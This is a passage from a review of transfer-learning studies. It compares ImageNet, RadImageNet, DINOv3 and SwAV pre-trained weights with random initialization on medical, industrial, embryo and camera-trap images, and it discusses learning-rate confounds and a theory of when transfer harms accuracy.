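| Lymph-node tissue | 10,000 | 83.2 | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 97.4 |

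ImageNet outperforms RadImageNet by an average of 1.2 points on the five radiology targets and 3.3 points on the tissue and skin targets, which are colour images. A source that resembles the target therefore seems to help a little, but not enough to offset ImageNet's other advantages. RadImageNet has fewer classes and comes from a limited number of patients, so its images are less varied.

The learning rate makes both comparisons less certain. The team used 0.00001 for every network and did not tune it. Matsoukas and colleagues tuned theirs and chose rates ten times higher for pre-trained networks and thirty times higher for randomly initialized ones, so the scores for randomly initialized networks here are probably too low. RadImageNet's scores may be too low as well, because Juodelyte and colleagues themselves recommend a higher rate for it than for ImageNet. RadImageNet's creators used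 a rate of 0.0001 and far fewer epochs. Juodelyte and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the two sources depends on the training settings, and do not claim that ImageNet is inherently better.

Georgiou and colleagues also found that ImageNet weights were a better starting point for generating scans than weights pre-trained on other medical images. Most of the scans in this test came from RadImageNet. On a separate set of brain scans, starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones improved FID from 37.93 to 29.34.

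### Different layers, similar answers

Juodelyte and colleagues also used CCA to compare the two pre-trained networks layer by layer. The networks became less alike after both were trained on the same knee scans, although this shared training should have made them more alike. They were even less similar than two networks with random weights.

Their predictions nevertheless agreed more often than chance would produce. If two networks have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and make independent mistakes, the probability that both are right or both are wrong on an image is

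$$a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

which is 82% when both are 90% accurate. The fine-tuned pairs exceeded this benchmark on average. It is an easy benchmark to beat, however, since some images are harder than others for any network. Two networks trained from random weights might have agreed just as often, but the team did not measure this.

The first-layer filters of the network pre-trained on ImageNet resembled Gabor filters, while those of the RadImageNet network were blurrier, and neither set changed much in fine-tuning. Since the two networks scored about the same on several targets, the exact form of these filters probably matters little. That fits the success of pre-training on fractal images, which also produces unusual first-layer filters.

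Across the seven targets, the AUC gain from pre-training did not correlate with how similar a layer stayed to its starting point. Juodelyte and colleagues infer that the benefit may not come only from reusing early features. They may be right, but the retinal experiments had already shown that similarity is a poor measure of reuse. The study also had no statistics-matched start, so it can't separate out how much of the gain comes from the scale of the weights. On breast ultrasound, pre-training on either source beat random weights by at least 5.8 points, and better-scaled weights could explain part of that, especially at such a low learning rate.

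### Steel, rubber and X-rays of castings

A newer question is whether weights trained on much larger image collections have made ImageNet weights obsolete. In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026) used the same small ConvNeXt to compare supervised ImageNet weights with weights from DINOv3, a family of networks that learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled web images. The DINOv3 version had learned by imitating a much larger network (distillation).

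Two of the tasks were to outline defects on steel surfaces and rubber rings. The third was to outline aircraft in aerial photographs, as a stand-in for inspection tasks with small objects. The fourth was to draw boxes around flaws in X-rays of metal castings. For each task, the team trained the task-specific layers and either froze or fine-tuned the pre-trained ones. Scores are out of 100, but the measure varies by task, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

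| Target | Training images | ImageNet, frozen | DINOv3, frozen | ImageNet, fine-tuned | DINOv3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel surfaces | 5,332 | 62.04 | 62.40 | 62.97 | 64.01 |
| Rubber rings | 158 | 73.25 | 72.32 | 73.26 | 75.60 |
| Aerial photographs | 4,474 | 72.89 | 70.36 | 82.88 | 84.50 |
| X-rays of castings | 706 | 21.32 | 7.88 | 29.74 | 27.84 |

After fine-tuning, DINOv3 was slightly ahead on the three sets of ordinary images and 1.9 points behind on the X-rays. The paper's text gives a gain of about 10 points over ImageNet for outlining defects, but the scores in its table differ by only 1.0 and 2.3. The team ran each configuration once, with standard settings and no tuning for individual datasets, so the difference on X-rays could easily be noise.

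With frozen weights, DINOv3's features were far less useful than ImageNet's for finding flaws in castings, and this gap is much too large to dismiss in that way. Gharbage and colleagues attribute it to the distance between X-rays and web images. But ImageNet also consists of colour photographs from the web, so distance alone does not explain why one set of weights did so much better than the other. The two sets of weights differ in training method, number of source images and use of distillation. DINOv3's frozen features were already behind on aerial photographs, so part of the problem may lie in detecting individual objects.

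Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, which suggests that the frozen DINOv3 network had lost information that further training could recover. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) prove in *Beyond Task Success* that if a frozen network responds identically to two images, no classifier on top can separate them. A network trained on web images might, for example, not respond to the faint changes in brightness that mark a flaw. Alternatively, the scale of DINOv3's responses may not have suited the detector's standard settings. Gharbage and colleagues' experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

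The castings trial also included no model trained from random initialization, so it doesn't show whether either kind of pre-training helped. Some benefit is likely with only 706 training images, since pre-training nearly tripled the score of a detector trained on 1,000 everyday photographs in He and colleagues' experiments.

Fine-tuning the ImageNet weights added 8.4 points on X-rays and 10.0 on aerial photographs, but less than one point on steel or rubber, so the amount of adaptation the network needed did not simply increase with how unusual the images looked. However, the tasks also differed, and the layers that outlined defects were themselves a large network that may have compensated for poorly suited features in the layers below.

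### Zebrafish embryos: 27.1% against 45.7%

In *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*, Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sort microscope images of embryos into ten classes: normal development, death, seven effects of disrupting particular chemical signals, and a class for embryos that the annotators could not identify. The full training set had 135,484 images but only about 3,400 embryos, because each embryo appeared in around 40 images taken within an hour. The test set had one image each of 781 other embryos.

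The 27.1% and the 45.7% both come from ResNet-50s trained with 5% of the labels, which covered about 168 embryos. Each is an average over learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1, with one run at each rate. The network trained from scratch completed all five runs. The one with supervised ImageNet weights failed to converge in two, which the researchers excluded, so 27.1% is the average of three runs. They also froze the first ten convolutional layers of every pre-trained network but none in the network trained from scratch, so the networks differed in both their starting weights and the number of layers being trained.

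The next table gives the average accuracy for each share of the labels, with the best single run in brackets. SwAV trains a model without labels by requiring two distorted copies of a picture to fall into the same group.

| Labels used | From scratch (%) | ImageNet, supervised (%) | ImageNet, SwAV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.7 (50.6) | 27.1 (30.6) | 58.8 (63.5) |
| 10% | 61.5 (66.7) | 57.0 (69.4) | 71.5 (74.8) |
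| 20% | 72.2 (75.5) | 75.4 (80.5) | 77.7 (79.9) |
| 50% | 84.6 (87.5) | 84.5 (86.6) | 82.2 (84.1) |
| 100% | 88.0 (89.2) | 88.6 (89.5) | 85.2 (87.8) |

Supervised ImageNet weights did clearly worse than random weights only with 5% of the labels. With 10%, they were worse on average but better in the best run, which shows how much the comparison depends on tuning. Choosing the best run by its test score makes every figure in brackets slightly too high.

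The harm at 5% probably came from a problem with fine-tuning on so few embryos, not from a lack of useful features. SwAV weights were learned from the same photographs and, with the same layers frozen, beat training from scratch by 13.1 points. When the researchers froze the whole network and trained a simple classifier with all the labels, the supervised weights reached 62.0% and the SwAV weights 53.9%, so the supervised features held at least as much accessible information about embryos.

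The individual runs support this. With 5% of the labels, accuracy was 30.6% at the lowest learning rate and 21.1% at the middle one, and training failed at the two highest. A rate below 0.01 might have worked better, but the team did not try one. With 10% of the labels, the highest rate instead gave the better result, 69.4% against 31.9% at the lowest, so training was erratic as well as poorly tuned. The study can't establish whether the scale of the inherited weights, the frozen layers or the choice of rates caused the problem.

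SwAV's ImageNet weights may be a better example of lasting harm. With all the labels, their average score was 2.8 points lower than that of training from scratch. The frozen layers alone can't explain this, because the supervised network had the same layers frozen and did slightly better than training from scratch. But the gap between the best runs was only 1.4 points, about the size of the sampling error in one score from 781 test images.

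The best result with 5% of the labels, 70.2%, came from SwAV pre-training on the embryo images themselves. The source was the target dataset with its labels removed, so this result is not directly comparable with the RadImageNet result, which it appears to reverse. Lautenschlager and colleagues also tried ImageNet followed by embryo images, which reached 66.8%, but that network trained on embryos for only 200 epochs, compared with 800 for the other, and its early layers stayed frozen throughout. The lower score therefore does not show that starting from ImageNet hurt performance.

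### Camera traps and a closer source

Camera traps photograph passing animals automatically. Their subjects overlap with ImageNet's, but the animals are often small, badly lit or half out of the frame. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), ImageNet weights led to higher accuracy on Kenyan wildlife than weights from Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of camera-trap pictures from Tanzania.

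The target task had 11,900 training images, 700 for each of 17 species. The researchers fine-tuned all the layers of a ResNet-50 and repeated each experiment three times. They trained with Adam, setting the initial learning rate at 0.005 for training from scratch and 0.002 for pre-trained networks, but did not compare several rates for each. Both rates are above Adam's usual default of 0.001.

ImageNet weights improved accuracy at every level of image difficulty. Serengeti weights gave only a small improvement over random weights, and adding a Serengeti stage after ImageNet did not raise accuracy further. This is weak evidence against choosing a source similar to the target, because the Serengeti training set had 11,200 images (700 for each of 16 species), less than a hundredth the size of ImageNet.

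The study is more informative about whether pre-training improves accuracy or only speeds up training. Every network trained until it classified 97% of its training images correctly, but those that started from random weights were less accurate on new images, as were the detectors that He and colleagues trained on 1,000 images. This points to useful features more than to a convenient scale, although a poorly chosen learning rate can also make a network fit its training images but generalise badly.

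Training from scratch took more than twice as many epochs as any other option. Adding a stage of training on Serengeti wildlife pictures after ImageNet reduced the number of epochs further but did not improve accuracy on new images.

Pre-training helped most with dik-diks (a small antelope), helmeted guineafowl and miscellaneous birds. It helped little or not at all with hippopotamuses and camels, although both are ImageNet classes. These results do not suggest that the network mainly reused knowledge of particular animals. A simpler explanation is that the species with the largest gains had the most room for improvement, since the networks trained from scratch did poorly on them.

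### When theory predicts harm

Pre-training on a distant source can do harm or just fail to help, depending on how one uses the weights. In Yoo and colleagues' theory of frozen features, pre-training on an unrelated source neither helps nor harms, because it leaves the network's features close to their random starting point.

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, allow the copied weights to keep training, and prove that they can then do harm. In their model, each image contains a signal that reveals its class and a patch of random noise. The signal is $u+v_1$ in the source task and $u+v_2$ in the target task, so $u$ is the part they share. A two-layer CNN copies a share $\alpha$ of its filters from a network trained on the source. Transfer lowers accuracy when

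$$\frac{\lVert u+v_2\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha N_1\sigma_2^2}{N_2\sigma_1^2}\;\ge\;C$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of source and target images, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the noise levels, and $C$ is a large constant.

For example, suppose the network copies every filter, the noise levels are equal, and the source has 100 times as many images as the target. If 100 is large enough to satisfy the second inequality, transfer does harm whenever the shared signal is at most a tenth as strong as the target's whole signal. The copied filters grew large while learning the source task but respond weakly to the target's signal, so they mostly amplify the target's noise.

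This defines domain distance precisely, as the weakness of the shared signal, but nobody can measure that from a set of X-rays. In Yuan and colleagues' simulations, transfer lowered accuracy when the two tasks shared no signal at all. It helped in all the tests they tabulate on real images, where source and target were different classes of CIFAR photographs.

Oversized weights may be one reason the runs on zebrafish embryos failed, but the theory doesn't directly apply to these runs because ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation. A weak signal shared between ImageNet and the embryo images can't fully explain the failures, since SwAV's weights were learned from the same ImageNet photographs and did help.

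### Comparing three starts on the target data

A direct way to settle such cases is to repeat Matsoukas and colleagues' comparison of pre-trained, statistics-matched and ordinary random weights on the target images. Researchers can compute the matched weights from the downloaded ones, so this requires no extra data. If $A_P$, $A_M$ and $A_R$ are the resulting accuracies, then

$$A_P-A_R=(A_M-A_R)+(A_P-A_M)$$

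The first bracketed term is the effect of scale, and the second is the effect of everything else in the weights, from learned filters to local attention. If the second term is close to zero, looking for a source that resembles the target is probably not worthwhile. If the whole difference is clearly negative, the pre-trained weights make performance worse.

None of the industrial, embryo or camera-trap studies included a matched start. In the embryo study, a matched start would show whether the scale of the weights caused the failed runs. If matched weights failed at the same learning rates, the learned features could not be the cause, but if they trained normally, scale would be an unlikely cause.

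The comparison is fair only if each start gets its own learning rate. One might try five rates per start, choose the best on validation images, and repeat that run three times with different random seeds. That comes to 24 runs, which is feasible with a few thousand images. Every network should have the same trainable layers and handle any averages stored by batch normalisation in the same way.

Georgiou and colleagues compared all three starts, and their matched weights did much worse than random ones. But they followed each model's published training recipe, and a different learning rate might have suited the matched weights better. The poor result could therefore mean that the pre-trained scale is bad for random weights, or only that the learning rate was wrong for that scale.

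Repeating the comparison with different amounts of labelled data is also worthwhile, because the embryo results changed direction between 5% and 20% of the labels. If the best learning rate is the lowest or highest one tried, as it was for the supervised ImageNet network at 5%, the search should continue beyond it before anyone concludes that pre-training hurts.
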